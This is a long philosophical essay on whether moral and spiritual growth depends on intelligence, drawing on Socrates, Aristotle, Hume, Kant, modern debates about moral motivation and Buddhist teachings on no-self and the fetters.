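# Whether moral and spiritual growth can be separated from gains in intelligence

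## What would it mean for moral and spiritual growth to be separate from intelligence?

Philosophers and religious teachers have long disagreed about whether reasoning better makes people morally better. On one view, which goes back to Socrates, virtue is a kind of knowledge, and anyone who truly understands what is good will do it. On the opposing view, kindness, courage and freedom from attachment require a different kind of training, or a good will that intelligence can't supply. Contemplative traditions such as Buddhism, which train the mind through meditation and reflection, have their own accounts of what reasoning can do. The disagreement matters in practice because some philosophers want to raise human intelligence with drugs or other technology, and AI companies are trying to build machines that reason far better than people do. In both cases, goodness might come with the added intelligence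 or might need separate work.

"Intelligence", "growth" and "separate" each have several meanings, and people who seem to disagree are sometimes only using the words differently.

### Intelligence, moral growth and spiritual growth

Psychologists use "intelligence" to mean the general ability to reason, learn and solve problems, which intelligence tests measure. A traveller uses it when she works out a foreign railway's ticket machine in a minute, with no instructions in her own language. The psychologist Linda Gottfredson (1994), in *Mainstream Science on Intelligence*, described it as "not merely book learning, a narrow academic skill, or test-taking smarts", and added that the tests do not measure character and are not meant to. She wrote this statement during an angry public controversy over intelligence research, and 52 of the 100 researchers who answered her invitation signed it. Seven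 of the others thought that it did not represent the mainstream, and four rejected general intelligence as a useful concept.

A definition of machine intelligence should not depend on human tests. The computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, proposed that intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in many different environments. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) ranks this among the definitions closest to consensus. Legg and Hutter's definition places no restriction on the goals, so a machine can count as intelligent whether its goals are good or bad.

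Some writers define intelligence broadly enough to include some moral understanding. The philosopher of education Robin Barrow argued in *Developing Intelligence* (1992) that to count as intelligent, a person must be able to tell an ethical question from a scientific or aesthetic one and handle each appropriately. This definition settles whether intelligence brings some moral understanding, but not whether intelligent people behave well. Barrow accepts that a criminal can be intelligent, because he treats intelligence as a capacity people have however they use it. The narrower definition leaves more of the question open, which is a reason to prefer it here.

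Moral growth is lasting improvement in moral judgement, in the motivation to act on it, or in conduct. For example, a shopkeeper used to keep quiet when customers overpaid. She comes to think of her silence as a kind of theft, it begins to bother her, and she starts handing the money back, as she still does years later. Her judgement, motivation and conduct have all improved, but they need not have improved together. Immanuel Kant, in *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals*, described a tradesman who honestly charges a child the same price as everyone else, but does so for his own advantage, because a fixed price is good for business.

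There can also be a gap between moral judgement and conduct. Most of the students in *Bridging the Divide*, a study of academic cheating, believed that cheating was wrong. Those who thought it morally wrong were less likely to cheat, but the effect was indirect and needed a sense of personal responsibility and some skill at not making excuses. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* describes a view on which, to act morally, a person has to notice that the situation is a moral one, judge which action is right, choose that action over the alternatives, and persist until it is done. Since any of these steps can fail, judgement and action should correlate positively but weakly, and they seem to.

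An experiment by Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, separated judging from choosing more directly. They gave 102 French university students ten dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save many. In one, deadly fumes are rising towards 53 hospital patients, and the student can divert them into a room where a single patient is asleep. For each dilemma, the students said whether the sacrifice was acceptable and whether they would carry it out. Students with more psychopathic traits, such as callousness, were more likely to say they would do it, but no more likely to call it acceptable. One possible explanation, which *Rational, emotional, or both?* reports, is that psychopathic people can tell right from wrong but lack the motivation to act on it. The evidence is thin, because the effect of the overall psychopathy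 score was barely statistically significant, the choices were hypothetical, and sacrificing one person to save 53 is not obviously the worse choice. Still, the experiment supports the claim that people's moral judgments can differ from their choices.

Spiritual growth, as contemplative traditions describe it, is a lasting reduction in attachment, fear, self-concern and dogmatic commitment. Attachment is clinging to people, possessions, views or one's own self that persists even when one judges it unwise. A dogmatic commitment is a belief held regardless of evidence or argument. Suppose a man loses a promotion to a colleague. Ten years ago he would have brooded for months, lain awake worrying about his future, resented every compliment she received and insisted that the decision was rigged, whatever evidence anyone showed him. Now he is disappointed for an afternoon, then sincerely congratulates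 her.

Ten years ago the same man could work out that brooding was useless, and he believed it, but neither the ability nor the belief had changed him. Spiritual growth is also distinct from moral growth. A hermit might lose all fear of death and do nothing for anyone, while an anxious, self-doubting nurse might look after her patients with great care for forty years.

### Sufficiency, necessity and independence

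The sufficiency claim is that a large enough gain in intelligence brings moral or spiritual growth by itself. The necessity claim is that moral or spiritual growth requires some level of intelligence, or some gain in it. Neither claim implies the other. For example, intelligence might be necessary for such growth but not sufficient, just as a fire needs air but air alone does not start one.

Intelligence might make moral or spiritual growth more likely even if it is neither enough for growth nor required for it, much as a good teacher helps a pupil who could have managed alone. Full independence is the stronger claim that intelligence makes growth neither more nor less likely.

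Kant opposed both the sufficiency claim and the strong forms of the necessity claim. He thought that intelligence, wit and judgement can become "extremely bad and mischievous" in someone whose will is not good, and that a villain's coolness makes him more dangerous. He also thought that people need no science or philosophy to know how to be honest and good, and that an ordinary person can hope to judge as rightly as any philosopher. But he did not treat morality as fully independent of intelligence. He addressed the moral law to rational beings, so a person needs some ability to reason to follow it. He also conceded that innocence "is easily seduced", and that philosophy helps people hold on to what they already know when their inclinations tempt them to argue against it.

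One brilliant but cruel person would refute strict sufficiency, provided that its defender has said how much intelligence is enough. Otherwise, the defender can always reply that the person was not intelligent enough, and no observation could count against the claim. If the claim is about gains in intelligence, the counterexample has to be someone who became much more intelligent but no better as a person.

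To refute the claim that intelligence makes moral growth more likely, researchers would have to study many people and find no such effect. One brilliant villain is not enough, just as one tall, thin man does not disprove that taller people tend to weigh more.

If a person of modest intelligence becomes much more generous, or much less afraid, without becoming any cleverer, then moral and spiritual growth requires neither high intelligence nor a gain in it. Growth could still require some minimum intelligence, and probably does, at least for moral judgement, since a newborn baby cannot weigh another person's interests. The dispute is about intelligence in the ordinary adult range and above.

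Moral and spiritual growth would not be fully independent of intelligence if intelligence had any influence on it. If researchers raised the intelligence of one group, left a comparable group alone, and found that the first group later behaved better on average, intelligence would have made a difference. The same would be true if the first group behaved worse, so Kant's dangerous villain also counts against full independence.

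### Three senses of "separable"

In the weakest sense, two things are separable if we can conceive of one without the other. We can describe a brilliant and cruel person without contradiction, unlike a married bachelor, but this shows very little about how common such people are. Barrow, writing about literature and history, distinguishes what is logically conceivable from what is "contingently unlikely", and the same distinction applies here. Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, is also about which combinations are possible, not which are common. Aristotle's practical wisdom, or reasoning well about how to live, is inseparable from good character even in this weak sense, because he held that it requires good character, but intelligence tests do not measure practical wisdom.

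Intelligence and moral growth are causally independent if raising or lowering a person's intelligence has no effect on their moral development.

The remaining sense is statistical. If intelligence and moral behavior were uncorrelated across people, a person's intelligence test score would not help predict how well they behave.

Separation in one of these senses usually doesn't imply separation in another. Traits can correlate without either one affecting the other. If a safe and well-fed childhood makes people both kinder and better at tests, intelligence and kindness will correlate, but a pill that raised intelligence might still do nothing for kindness. Intelligence can also affect conduct without correlating with it. If it helps people see how their actions affect others, but also helps them cheat without being caught, the two effects could cancel out.

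### What a modest correlation amounts to

Gottfredson and her signatories called the relation between IQ and law-abidingness "modest but consistent". A hypothetical example of a modest relation would be a correlation of 0.2 between intelligence and moral conduct, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one.

With a correlation of 0.2, intelligence would account for 4% (0.2 squared) of the variance in conduct, a statistical measure of how much people's conduct differs. Accounting for variance in this sense does not imply causing it.

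Another way to read the same correlation is to draw two people at random and ask how often the more intelligent one is also the better behaved. Liu, Carlson and Kelley (2019) describe a measure of this kind, which an earlier researcher named Dunlap proposed: the chance that two random people come in the same order on both traits. If the two traits jointly follow a bell curve (a bivariate normal distribution), the chance is

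1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

where r is the correlation. The formula follows from a standard result in *The Bivariate Normal Copula* (2009). Kendall's tau is the chance that a pair keeps its order across the two traits minus the chance that the order reverses, and for this distribution it equals (2/π) arcsin(r). The two chances add up to 1, so the chance of keeping the order is (1 + tau)/2, which is the formula above. With r = 0.2, arcsin(r) is about 0.201, and dividing by π gives 0.064. The more intelligent of the two people would be the better behaved about 56% of the time. A coin toss would get it right 50% of the time, and a correlation of 0.5 would raise the figure to 67%.

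On the same assumptions, about a third of people with an IQ of 130 would behave worse than average. So even if more intelligent people modestly tend to behave better, it should not be surprising to meet a brilliant and unpleasant person. The tendency would still be real, since in a million random pairs of people, the more intelligent person would behave better in roughly 564,000.

### Comparing people and changing one person

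The 56% figure is a comparison between two different people, not a prediction of what would happen to either of them if he became more intelligent. Reading it as such a prediction is probably the most common mistake in this subject.

Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013), in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science*, collected cases in which a relation found across people reverses within each person. Children with higher IQs go on to drink more alcohol as adults, even though drinking impairs thinking. People who respond faster on mental tests also tend to be more accurate, but a person who hurries makes more mistakes. According to *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science*, people who are more afraid also avoid more, but when researchers followed individuals over time, some showed no such link, and a few were more likely to approach a situation when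 it frightened them.

Sometimes a pattern found across many people also holds within one person. *Ergodic Subspace Analysis* gives the example of height and weight, since taller people tend to be heavier and a child who grows taller also gets heavier. In *Nonergodicity and Simpson's paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control*, Mistry, Branigan and colleagues (2026) write that inferring one from the other is safe only if the same statistical pattern holds for every individual and stays the same over time. They studied more than 4,000 young people who had to respond quickly to a signal but hold back when a second signal told them to stop. Links between brain activity and performance that appeared in comparisons between people often reversed when the researchers tracked each person from trial to trial. These changes took place over minutes and had nothing to do with morality, but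 they show that the inference can get even the direction of a relationship wrong.

Intelligence and conduct may well fail both conditions. One person might use a sharper mind to understand his neighbours, while another uses it to swindle them. A person might also use his intelligence to swindle people at twenty and to understand them at fifty.

Much of the evidence about change within one person concerns brain damage. *Gender and Hemispheric Asymmetries in Acquired Sociopathy* describes a patient known as EVR, a financial officer at a house-building firm, who had surgery to remove a brain tumour. *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?* describes him before the operation as a happily married father of two and a leader in his community. Afterwards his cognitive performance was normal, but his social conduct collapsed, and he went bankrupt and lost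 his wife and friends. His case shows that normal intelligence is not enough to maintain good conduct, but not whether higher intelligence would have made him a better man.

Answering this directly would require raising people's intelligence and observing their behaviour for years afterwards. In 1994 Gottfredson and her signatories wrote that IQ changes little after childhood and that nobody yet knew how to raise low IQs permanently. People's knowledge and beliefs change throughout their lives, and these changes are easy to mistake for gains in intelligence. Barrow distinguishes the two by saying that intelligence concerns how people deal with what they know, whereas information can sit in a book until someone intelligent retrieves it. A woman who reads about how battery hens live and stops buying cheap eggs has learned a fact. A man who discovers that his neighbours of another religion do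 not hate him has dropped a false belief. Both may have grown morally, but an intelligence test would probably score them the same as before. So if a course in ethics made students more generous, that would be evidence for the power of teaching, but not for the sufficiency claim. Intelligence might still matter indirectly, because a quicker student may take in the argument sooner, though she may not act on it.

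## Does knowing what is right lead a person to do it?

A clever student can follow an argument for giving to the poor, agree with it, and give nothing. Socrates would have said that she had not really understood it. His view that virtue is knowledge, known as Socratic intellectualism, provides the most direct argument for the sufficiency claim: intelligence leads to knowledge of what is good, and anyone who has that knowledge acts on it. Both steps are open to doubt, because a clever person may never learn what is good, or may know it and do something else. Akrasia, acting against one's own judgement of what is best, looks like a common example of knowing what is good and not doing it.

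### Socrates on being overcome by pleasure

In Plato's *Protagoras*, which W. R. M. Lamb translated in 1924, Socrates argues that akrasia never happens. He asks Protagoras, a professional teacher of virtue, whether knowledge governs a person or whether pleasure, anger, love and fear can drag it about like a slave. Most people think that a man often knows what is best but does something worse because pleasure overcomes him. Socrates replies with an argument that runs roughly like this:

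1. Pleasure is the only good and pain the only evil. People call overeating bad because illness follows, and surgery good because health follows. They cannot give a reason that has nothing to do with pleasure or pain.
2. "Good" and "pleasant" are therefore two names for the same thing, and either word can replace the other.
3. People explain akrasia by saying that a man does what he knows is bad because pleasure overcomes him. After the replacement, he does what he knows is bad because good overcomes him, which sounds ridiculous.
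4. The good that overcame him must have been smaller than the evil that came with it, or he would have done nothing wrong. So "being overcome" means accepting a larger evil in return for a smaller good.
5. Pleasures and pains differ only in amount, and a person who weighs them takes whichever course comes out better.
6. Objects look bigger when they are near, and so do pleasures and pains.
7. A man who makes the bad bargain has therefore mistaken the amounts, and that mistake is ignorance.

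Suppose an evening's drinking gives a man 5 units of pleasure and the hangover gives him 8 units of pain. If he drinks, Socrates would infer that he judged the pain of the hangover to be less than 5 units. A man skilled in what Socrates calls the art of measurement would have judged it correctly and not drunk. Plato has Socrates conclude that being overcome by pleasure is "ignorance in the highest degree".

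Socrates tells his imaginary opponents that all his conclusions depend on pleasure and the good being the same thing, and he invites them to take that premise back if they can. They have good reason to, because if keeping a promise is good for some reason besides pleasure, a person can knowingly give up the better thing for the pleasanter one. The third step then no longer leads to a ridiculous conclusion.

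Protagoras is wary of the hedonist premise at first, and Socrates may not have believed it either. Wilburn (2016) attributes the hedonism to ordinary people and to Protagoras, and reads the argument as directed at them. On that reading, Socrates shows that hedonists cannot explain akrasia in the usual way, but he proves nothing about people who value other things. Scholars still debate the matter, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Weakness of Will* lists papers on it from 2014, 2022 and 2023.

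Hedonism alone is not enough for the conclusion. The drinker might agree that pleasure is the only good, correctly expect 8 units of pain, and drink anyway, because the glass is in front of him and the hangover is tomorrow. Socrates rules this out in the fifth step by assuming that people always choose what they estimate to be better. His listeners agree, but he never argues for it. The Scottish philosopher David Hume rejected the assumption in his *Treatise of Human Nature*. In the section *Of the influencing motives of the will*, he wrote that a trivial good can produce a stronger desire than a great one, and that this is no stranger than a machine in which a one-pound weight lifts a hundred pounds "by the advantage of its situation". Socrates compares choice to a pair of scales, on which the heavier side always goes down. If choice works more like Hume's machine, the drinker can estimate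 the pleasure and pain correctly and still choose the worse option.

Socrates applies his claim to belief as well as knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* quotes him as saying that nobody who "either knows or believes" that a better course is open to him will continue on his present one. This makes the claim much easier to attack, since plenty of smokers say, while smoking, that it would be better to put the cigarette out.

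The drinker is also measuring only his own pleasures and pains. Measuring them perfectly would make him prudent, but it might also make him a swindler if swindling paid well enough. Socrates links prudence to virtue by getting his companions to agree that all actions aimed at a pleasant and painless life are honourable, which is hard to accept when someone swindles others to live comfortably. He then defines fear as the expectation of evil, much as the Stoics later did, and argues that cowards are ignorant of what is really dreadful. Protagoras nods reluctantly and then goes silent. In other dialogues Plato argues that injustice ruins the unjust man's own life. Without such an argument, the art of measurement gives people no reason to be kind to strangers.

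### Aristotle on cleverness, habit and the drunk man's verses

Aristotle, in Book VII of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, objects that Socrates' view "plainly contradicts the observed facts". Before his appetite takes hold, the akratic man clearly does not think that he ought to give in to it. Aristotle contrasts him with the self-indulgent man, who believes that one should always pursue the pleasure at hand. An argument might reform the self-indulgent man by changing his mind, but the akratic man already agrees with it. Aristotle mentions a proverb that fits his situation: "when water chokes, what is one to wash it down with?" (He goes on to say that the akratic man is nevertheless the easier to cure, because he regrets what he does.)

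Aristotle argues that someone can know an act is wrong and do it anyway, because people can have knowledge without using it. Suppose a diabetic man knows that sugar harms him and that baklava is soaked in syrup. At a wedding, he thinks only about how sweet and delicious the baklava is, and his appetite leads him to eat it. He still knows that sugar harms him, but he fails to apply that knowledge to the pastry in his hand.

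A person might say "I really shouldn't" even as he gives in to temptation. Aristotle thinks that saying this doesn't prove he really knows it. A drunk man can recite the verses of Empedocles, a beginner can string together the phrases of a science he does not yet know, and an actor can speak his lines on a stage. For Aristotle, knowledge has to become part of a person, "and that takes time".

This explanation brings Aristotle partway back to Socrates, because he concedes that passion never overcomes general knowledge, only a person's grasp of the particular case. The concession fits some akratic people better than others. Aristotle also says that some people deliberate and then fail to act on their decision, which he calls weakness, as opposed to impetuosity. Someone who has just thought about a particular drink and decided against it seems to know more than a drunk person reciting verses.

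In his other reply, in Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle describes cleverness as the ability to achieve whatever goal a person has set. It is admirable if the goal is noble and "mere smartness" if the goal is bad. A nurse and a poisoner may both calculate a dose correctly using the same arithmetic. Cleverness in this sense is close to what Legg and Hutter meant by intelligence, so Aristotle would not have expected more of it to make anyone morally better.

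Aristotle thought that practical wisdom requires both cleverness and a correct view of what to aim at. He held that only a good person sees this clearly, because wickedness distorts people's view of the ends for which they act, so nobody can be practically wise without being good. He observed that young people become excellent geometers, but nobody expects them to have practical wisdom, because it takes long experience of particular situations. He also reported that people called Thales and Anaxagoras wise about difficult and divine matters but ignorant of their own advantage.

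Aristotle also thought that goodness depends on wisdom. Children and animals can be naturally brave or fair, but without reason these dispositions do harm, just as a strong man who cannot see falls harder. Aristotle thought Socrates was right that the virtues all involve practical wisdom, but wrong that they are simply forms of it. Since practical wisdom also requires some cleverness, he accepted a version of the necessity claim while rejecting the sufficiency claim. He did not say how much cleverness a good person needs, but his examples of practically wise people include the statesman Pericles and those who manage their households well.

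If wisdom requires virtue and full virtue requires wisdom, it is hard to see how anyone acquires either. Aristotle's answer, in Book II of the same work, is habituation. People become just by doing just acts, as builders learn to build by building. A girl hands back a borrowed toy because her father makes her. After a few hundred such acts, she starts to mind when someone keeps what is not theirs, so she already cares about fairness by the time she can reason about it. Aristotle adds in Book VII that people learn the starting points of action from virtue, natural or habituated, and not from argument. An equally clever child who grew up among thieves would reason just as well from different starting points.

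Habituation passes on whatever the community practises, good or bad. A well-brought-up Athenian boy learned to be generous to his friends and to own slaves without discomfort. Noticing such a mistake takes critical thinking, so intelligence might help to correct a bad upbringing. But it does not do so reliably, since Aristotle defended slavery in his *Politics*.

### Can reason move the will?

Aristotle had remarked that intellect by itself "moves nothing". Hume turned a similar thought into an argument. Reasoning, he says, can either work out relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, or discover causes and effects in the world. Arithmetic alone never makes anyone act. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay his debts. Knowledge of causes doesn't make a person act either, unless he cares about the effects. Suppose that two people learn that mosquito nets prevent malaria.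 One buys nets because she wants fewer children to die, while the other does nothing because he is indifferent to the children.

Hume infers from this that reason can't resist a passion either. Only an opposing impulse can hold back a passion, and reason alone produces none, so he calls it "the slave of the passions". He also argues separately that a belief can be false because it represents the world as being a certain way, but anger or thirst represents nothing, so no fact can contradict it. Even when a passion rests on a false belief or leads a person to choose means that will not work, strictly speaking only the judgement is unreasonable. This is why he says that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger, since that preference, though monstrous, involves no error of reasoning.

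Hume thought reasoning could change what a person wants by correcting false beliefs. He would stop wanting a fruit, for example, if someone convinced him that it tasted foul. Similarly, a man who hates his neighbours because he believes they poisoned his dog may stop hating them when he learns that they did not. Better reasoning can therefore improve conduct a good deal, provided that the person already wants something decent and has been mistaken about the facts.

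Many people would object that they have felt reason overcome a desire, for instance when they kept working while friends called them outside. Hume replies that a calm passion overcame it. He argues that benevolence, kindness to children, love of life and a general desire for good disturb the mind so little that people mistake them for reason. This may be true, but it is suspiciously convenient, because Hume can attribute any apparent case of reason overcoming desire to a passion too calm to notice.

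Despite his warning about intelligence without a good will, Kant disagrees with Hume about whether reason can motivate action by itself. *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* argues that the true purpose of reason in practical life is to produce a good will. Kant imagines a man who has always enjoyed helping people until grief extinguishes his sympathy. The man still helps someone in distress, with no inclination to do it, because it is his duty. Kant thinks that this action, unlike the earlier cheerful ones, has real moral worth. Its motive is respect for the moral law, which he calls a feeling "self-effected through a concept of reason". In Kant's view, then, reason can create a motive where no suitable desire existed.

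What Kant means by reason is very different from what intelligence tests measure. He imagines a man in financial trouble who wonders whether to borrow money on a promise he does not mean to keep. Kant tells him to ask whether he could will that everyone in trouble did the same. He could not, because nobody would then believe such promises and making them would be pointless. Kant says that this reasoning takes no shrewdness or experience of the world. A brilliant villain can do it as easily as anyone else, and is a villain because he ignores the result. Unlike Socrates, Kant was not confident that people who know what is right will do it. He wrote that human beings can readily grasp the idea of a pure practical reason but find it hard to make it effective in their lives.

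Kant's argument about the purpose of reason is weak. He assumes that nature gives a creature each faculty for the purpose it suits best. Instinct would have served happiness better than reason does, he argues, so reason must be for something higher. Few biologists would accept the assumption, but his claim about respect doesn't depend on it. Kant's ethics also doesn't rest entirely on the famous opening sentence about the good will. Wood says in *The Good Will* that it becomes hard to keep believing it does as readers get to know Kant's work better.

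Kant would say that reason moved the grieving man to help, and Hume would say that some calm benevolence survived his grief. The man himself couldn't tell which was true, because on Hume's account a calm passion feels just like reason. But neither explanation supports the sufficiency claim. If Hume is right, a more intelligent man would help more effectively only if he already cared. If Kant is right, the man already had all the reason he needed, and a higher score on an intelligence test would have added nothing to it.

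### The amoralist and the depressed man

Modern philosophers usually ask a more modest question than Socrates did. Moral internalists hold that sincerely judging an act right necessarily motivates a person, at least somewhat, to do it. Externalists hold that judgement and motivation usually go together because most people have some further desire, such as sympathy or a wish to be moral. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006, revised 2016), philosophers now seem universally to reject the idea that moral motivation ordinarily overrides all other motives.

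Internalists can therefore accept most of what people call weakness of will. *Weakness of the Will*, another encyclopedia article, describes a student who goes to a party although she believes it would be best to stay in and study. Her case is compatible with internalism if she is even slightly motivated to study, but it is still a serious problem for Socrates's view. R. M. Hare and Gary Watson agree with Socrates that strict akrasia is impossible, while Donald Davidson, Alfred Mele and many others try to explain how it can happen.

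The philosopher Michael Smith argues for internalism by appealing to how people's motivation changes when they change their minds about what is right. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of his argument, Jones pickets an abortion clinic until a friend persuades her that abortion is permissible. Everyone would then expect her to stop picketing. Smith says an externalist has to explain this by a general desire to do whatever is right. He thinks people moved by such a desire make a fetish of morality, because good people care about justice and about those they love, not only about doing right.

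Externalists answer that a person can have both motives. A father who sits up with his sick son acts out of love, but he would also do it on a night when he felt only exhaustion and duty. Sigrún Svavarsdóttir, an externalist philosopher, adds that a wish to be moral can lead someone to care about another person, and that this care can later continue on its own. This seems right, and it leaves Smith's argument weak, because both sides can explain why Jones goes home.

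The externalists' favourite test case is the amoralist, who seems to know what is right but is not moved to do it. Imagine a landlord who explains better than most people why it is wrong to evict a sick tenant in midwinter, gives sensible answers about new cases, and then evicts her without any qualms. Internalists usually say that he is using "wrong" in inverted commas, to mean what other people call wrong. *Is Moral Internalism Supported by Folk Intuitions?* describes the usual exchange, in which internalists expect us to deny that such a man has made a moral judgement and externalists reply that they can conceive of one who has. His good answers about new cases favour the externalists, because someone only repeating other people's opinions would have trouble with a case that nobody had discussed.

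A harder case for internalists is a woman who has spent twenty years helping the sick and poor. She decides that she has done enough and loses all motivation to continue, but she still thinks that she ought to. Nobody can say that she doesn't know what "ought" means. Some internalists reply that a judgement counts as moral as long as it is connected to others that did come with motivation, such as the ones she made when she was younger. This preserves a kind of necessary link between moral judgement and motivation, but it doesn't give her a motive to keep helping.

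Depression raises a different difficulty, because a depressed man may believe that he ought to telephone his widowed mother and still lie looking at the phone. Smith can accept this, because he claims only that judgement brings motivation in people who are practically rational. The philosopher Russ Shafer-Landau thinks that moral beliefs can motivate by themselves but may fail to in serious depression, and he calls his view externalism, so some of the dispute is evidently about labels.

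According to *Depression, listlessness, and moral motivation* (2011), depression is a credible counterexample only if the actual illness, not a philosopher's imaginary version of it, leaves people unmoved by their moral judgements. That is a fair demand, because an actual depressed man might feel terrible guilt about the phone call, which suggests that he has some motivation. He might also have come to believe that his mother is happier without him, in which case his judgement has changed.

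The philosopher Adina Roskies looked for real amoralists among people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain. One well-known patient is EVR, the financial officer whose life fell apart after surgery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports her view that these patients reason about morality at a normal level but do not reliably act on their judgements. They also lack the usual change in skin conductance in response to emotionally charged stimuli, which she takes as evidence that they lack motivation.

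Her critics reply that the patients may have lost their moral concepts, or may still feel some motivation. The skin measurements are only indirect evidence of motivation, so these cases may not refute internalism. They are a bigger problem for Socrates, who would have to say that people who judge normally and then behave badly do not believe what they say.

If moral judgements always bring motivation, as internalism holds, and beliefs alone never do, as Hume held, then moral judgements are not beliefs. They would have to be something more like desires, and a person could not acquire them just by learning facts. Many philosophers avoid this conclusion by rejecting internalism. Swartzer (2015), in *Humean Externalism and the Argument from Depression*, calls the combination of Hume's theory with externalism a dominant position. If that position is right, someone could know every moral truth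 without being motivated to act on any of them.

Even if the internalists are right, it does not follow that knowing what is right is enough to make a person do it. They claim only that moral judgment brings some motivation, and a faint wish to be honest is unlikely to stop a clerk who could steal a year's salary without risk.

### "He never really knew"

A follower of Socrates can say that the drinker, the landlord and the brain-damaged patient never really knew what was right, or they would have acted on it. The trouble with this answer is that no example seems able to refute it. If a man claims that all real musicians practise every day, and says that any pianist who doesn't is not a real musician, he is only telling us how he uses the word "real". Roskies makes the same complaint about the internalist claim that judgement always motivates rational people, which is true by definition if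 being rational includes wanting to do what one judges best.

The reply that someone who fails to act lacks real knowledge is circular unless its defender can say what real knowledge is without mentioning whether the person acts. Socrates' account meets this condition. He says the drinker misjudges the size of tomorrow's pain, and we could test this by asking the drinker to rate the hangover on Tuesday, on Friday with the glass in his hand, and on Saturday morning. If his estimate falls on Friday and recovers on Saturday, the result supports Socrates. If it stays at 8 out of 10 throughout and he drinks anyway, Socrates is wrong about him. Aristotle's account also meets the condition, because a teacher can find out whether a beginner recognises a new example of what he has been reciting without waiting to see how he behaves.

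The modern philosophers John McDowell and Margaret Little hold a subtler version of this view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they think an ordinary moral belief may leave a person unmoved, but a virtuous person's belief is part of a complete understanding of the situation and of how to live, and necessarily motivates. Suppose a man has known for years that his widowed mother is lonely. One Sunday he arrives early and finds that she has laid two places at the table, one for his dead father. After that he visits every week. It is natural to say that he had not really known how lonely she was before then.

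Hume would say that he knew it all along, and that the second plate stirred his sympathy. To choose between the two explanations, we would need someone who understands loneliness just as vividly but does not care. A swindler who preys on a widow might be such a person. He may know what her evenings are like, when she is most likely to answer the phone and what she longs to hear, because he uses that knowledge to get into her house. McDowell and Little could reply that he still fails to grasp that her loneliness matters. If grasping this means caring about her, their claim is true by definition. If it means something else, they need to explain how we could tell whether the swindler grasps it.

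Even if the son gained a deeper kind of knowledge that Sunday, he did not become more intelligent. He gained that knowledge by arriving early and seeing a plate. A cleverer son might have worked it out sooner from her voice on the telephone, but the swindler might have worked it out that way too.

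## What do contemplative traditions say learning and reasoning can and cannot do?

A person can agree that clinging causes suffering and still cling. Most contemplative traditions accept this, but they disagree about whether such a person lacks practice, ethical discipline, help from God or a different kind of knowledge.

The *Theravāda Vinayapiṭaka*, the monastic code of one of the oldest Buddhist schools, describes how several hundred monks reacted to news of the Buddha's death. Some wailed and threw themselves to the ground. Others stayed calm and said that everything put together is impermanent. The elder Kassapa reminded the mourners of the Buddha's teaching that people are parted from everything they love. They had presumably heard it many times, and nothing in the story suggests that they doubted it.

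### No-self and the ten fetters

The Buddha taught that no unchanging self underlies a person's changing states, a doctrine known in English as no-self. He divided a person into five "aggregates": the body, feelings, perceptions, volitional formations such as intentions and habits, and consciousness. He concluded that none of them is a self, because all five change and nobody can make them different just by willing it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Buddha*, the doctrine still allows for a conventional self made up of the aggregates, much as a football club can survive the departure of every player. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some interpreters think the Buddha's words also leave open the possibility of a self beyond the aggregates. Their critics reply that classical Indian philosophers, Buddhist or not, understood him to deny the self altogether.

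Buddhists do not expect even a quick student to be freed just by following the argument that nothing in her is a self. dhamma.gift's *Saṁyutta Nikāya*, a translation from one of the main collections of the Buddha's discourses, has a story about a gravely ill monk called Khemaka. Some elders sent a messenger to ask whether he regarded any of the aggregates, the physical and mental processes that make up a person, as his self. When he said he did not, they concluded that he must be an arahant, a fully awakened person who has no craving or ignorance left. Khemaka replied that he was not, because he still had the notion "I am", although he could not identify anything as what he was.

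After the elders had repeatedly sent a messenger to him with questions, Khemaka went to answer them himself. He compared the notion "I am" to the scent of a lotus, which belongs to the flower as a whole and not to its petals, stalk or pistils. He also compared it to the smell of lye or cow dung that stays in a washed cloth until its owners store it in a scented casket. The translator's note explains that Khemaka had lost the view that he had a self but not the conceit "I am", much as a habit can persist after a person knows better.

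Khemaka had direct insight, and so did Nārada, a monk in *At Kosambī*. Nārada said that he had seen the truth for himself but was still not an arahant. He compared himself to a thirsty traveller who looks into a desert well and sees water but has no rope or bucket. In another translation of the same discourse, *Saṃyutta Nikāya 12*, the questioner asks for personal knowledge apart from faith, tradition and reasoned reflection, which is the kind of knowledge Nārada had.

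Khemaka said that the last of the conceit disappears when a person keeps contemplating how the aggregates arise and pass away. In the story, he and sixty elders became fully awakened as he explained this. So Buddhists do think a spoken explanation can bring about awakening, at least in monks who have already trained for years.

dhamma.gift's *The Book of the Tens* lists ten fetters that a person must break to be free. *The Sutta List of Ten Fetters*, a page on a personal website, matches them to the traditional stages of awakening:

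| Stage | What happens to the fetters |
|---|---|
| Stream-enterer | Belief in a self, doubt, and attachment to rites and observances end |
| Once-returner | Sensual desire and ill will weaken |
| Non-returner | Sensual desire and ill will end |
| Arahant | Craving for existence with form, craving for formless existence, conceit, restlessness and ignorance end |

The first three fetters are at least partly intellectual mistakes. Attachment to rites, for example, means treating rules and ceremonies as if they could liberate a person by themselves. Argument can presumably help with such mistakes, though Buddhists hold that only insight ends them for good. Ill will lasts longer and conceit longer still, so someone may stop believing in a self years before they stop comparing themselves with colleagues.

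### Hearing, reflection and cultivation

Buddhists also distinguish three kinds of wisdom, which come from hearing, reflection and cultivation. A woman who hears a teacher explain that her body is impermanent, and accepts it, has wisdom from hearing. She gains wisdom from reflection when she compares photographs of her grandmother at twenty and at ninety, thinks about what they imply for her, and becomes convinced. She has wisdom from cultivation when, after months of watching sensations come and go in meditation, she finds that a new grey hair no longer upsets her.

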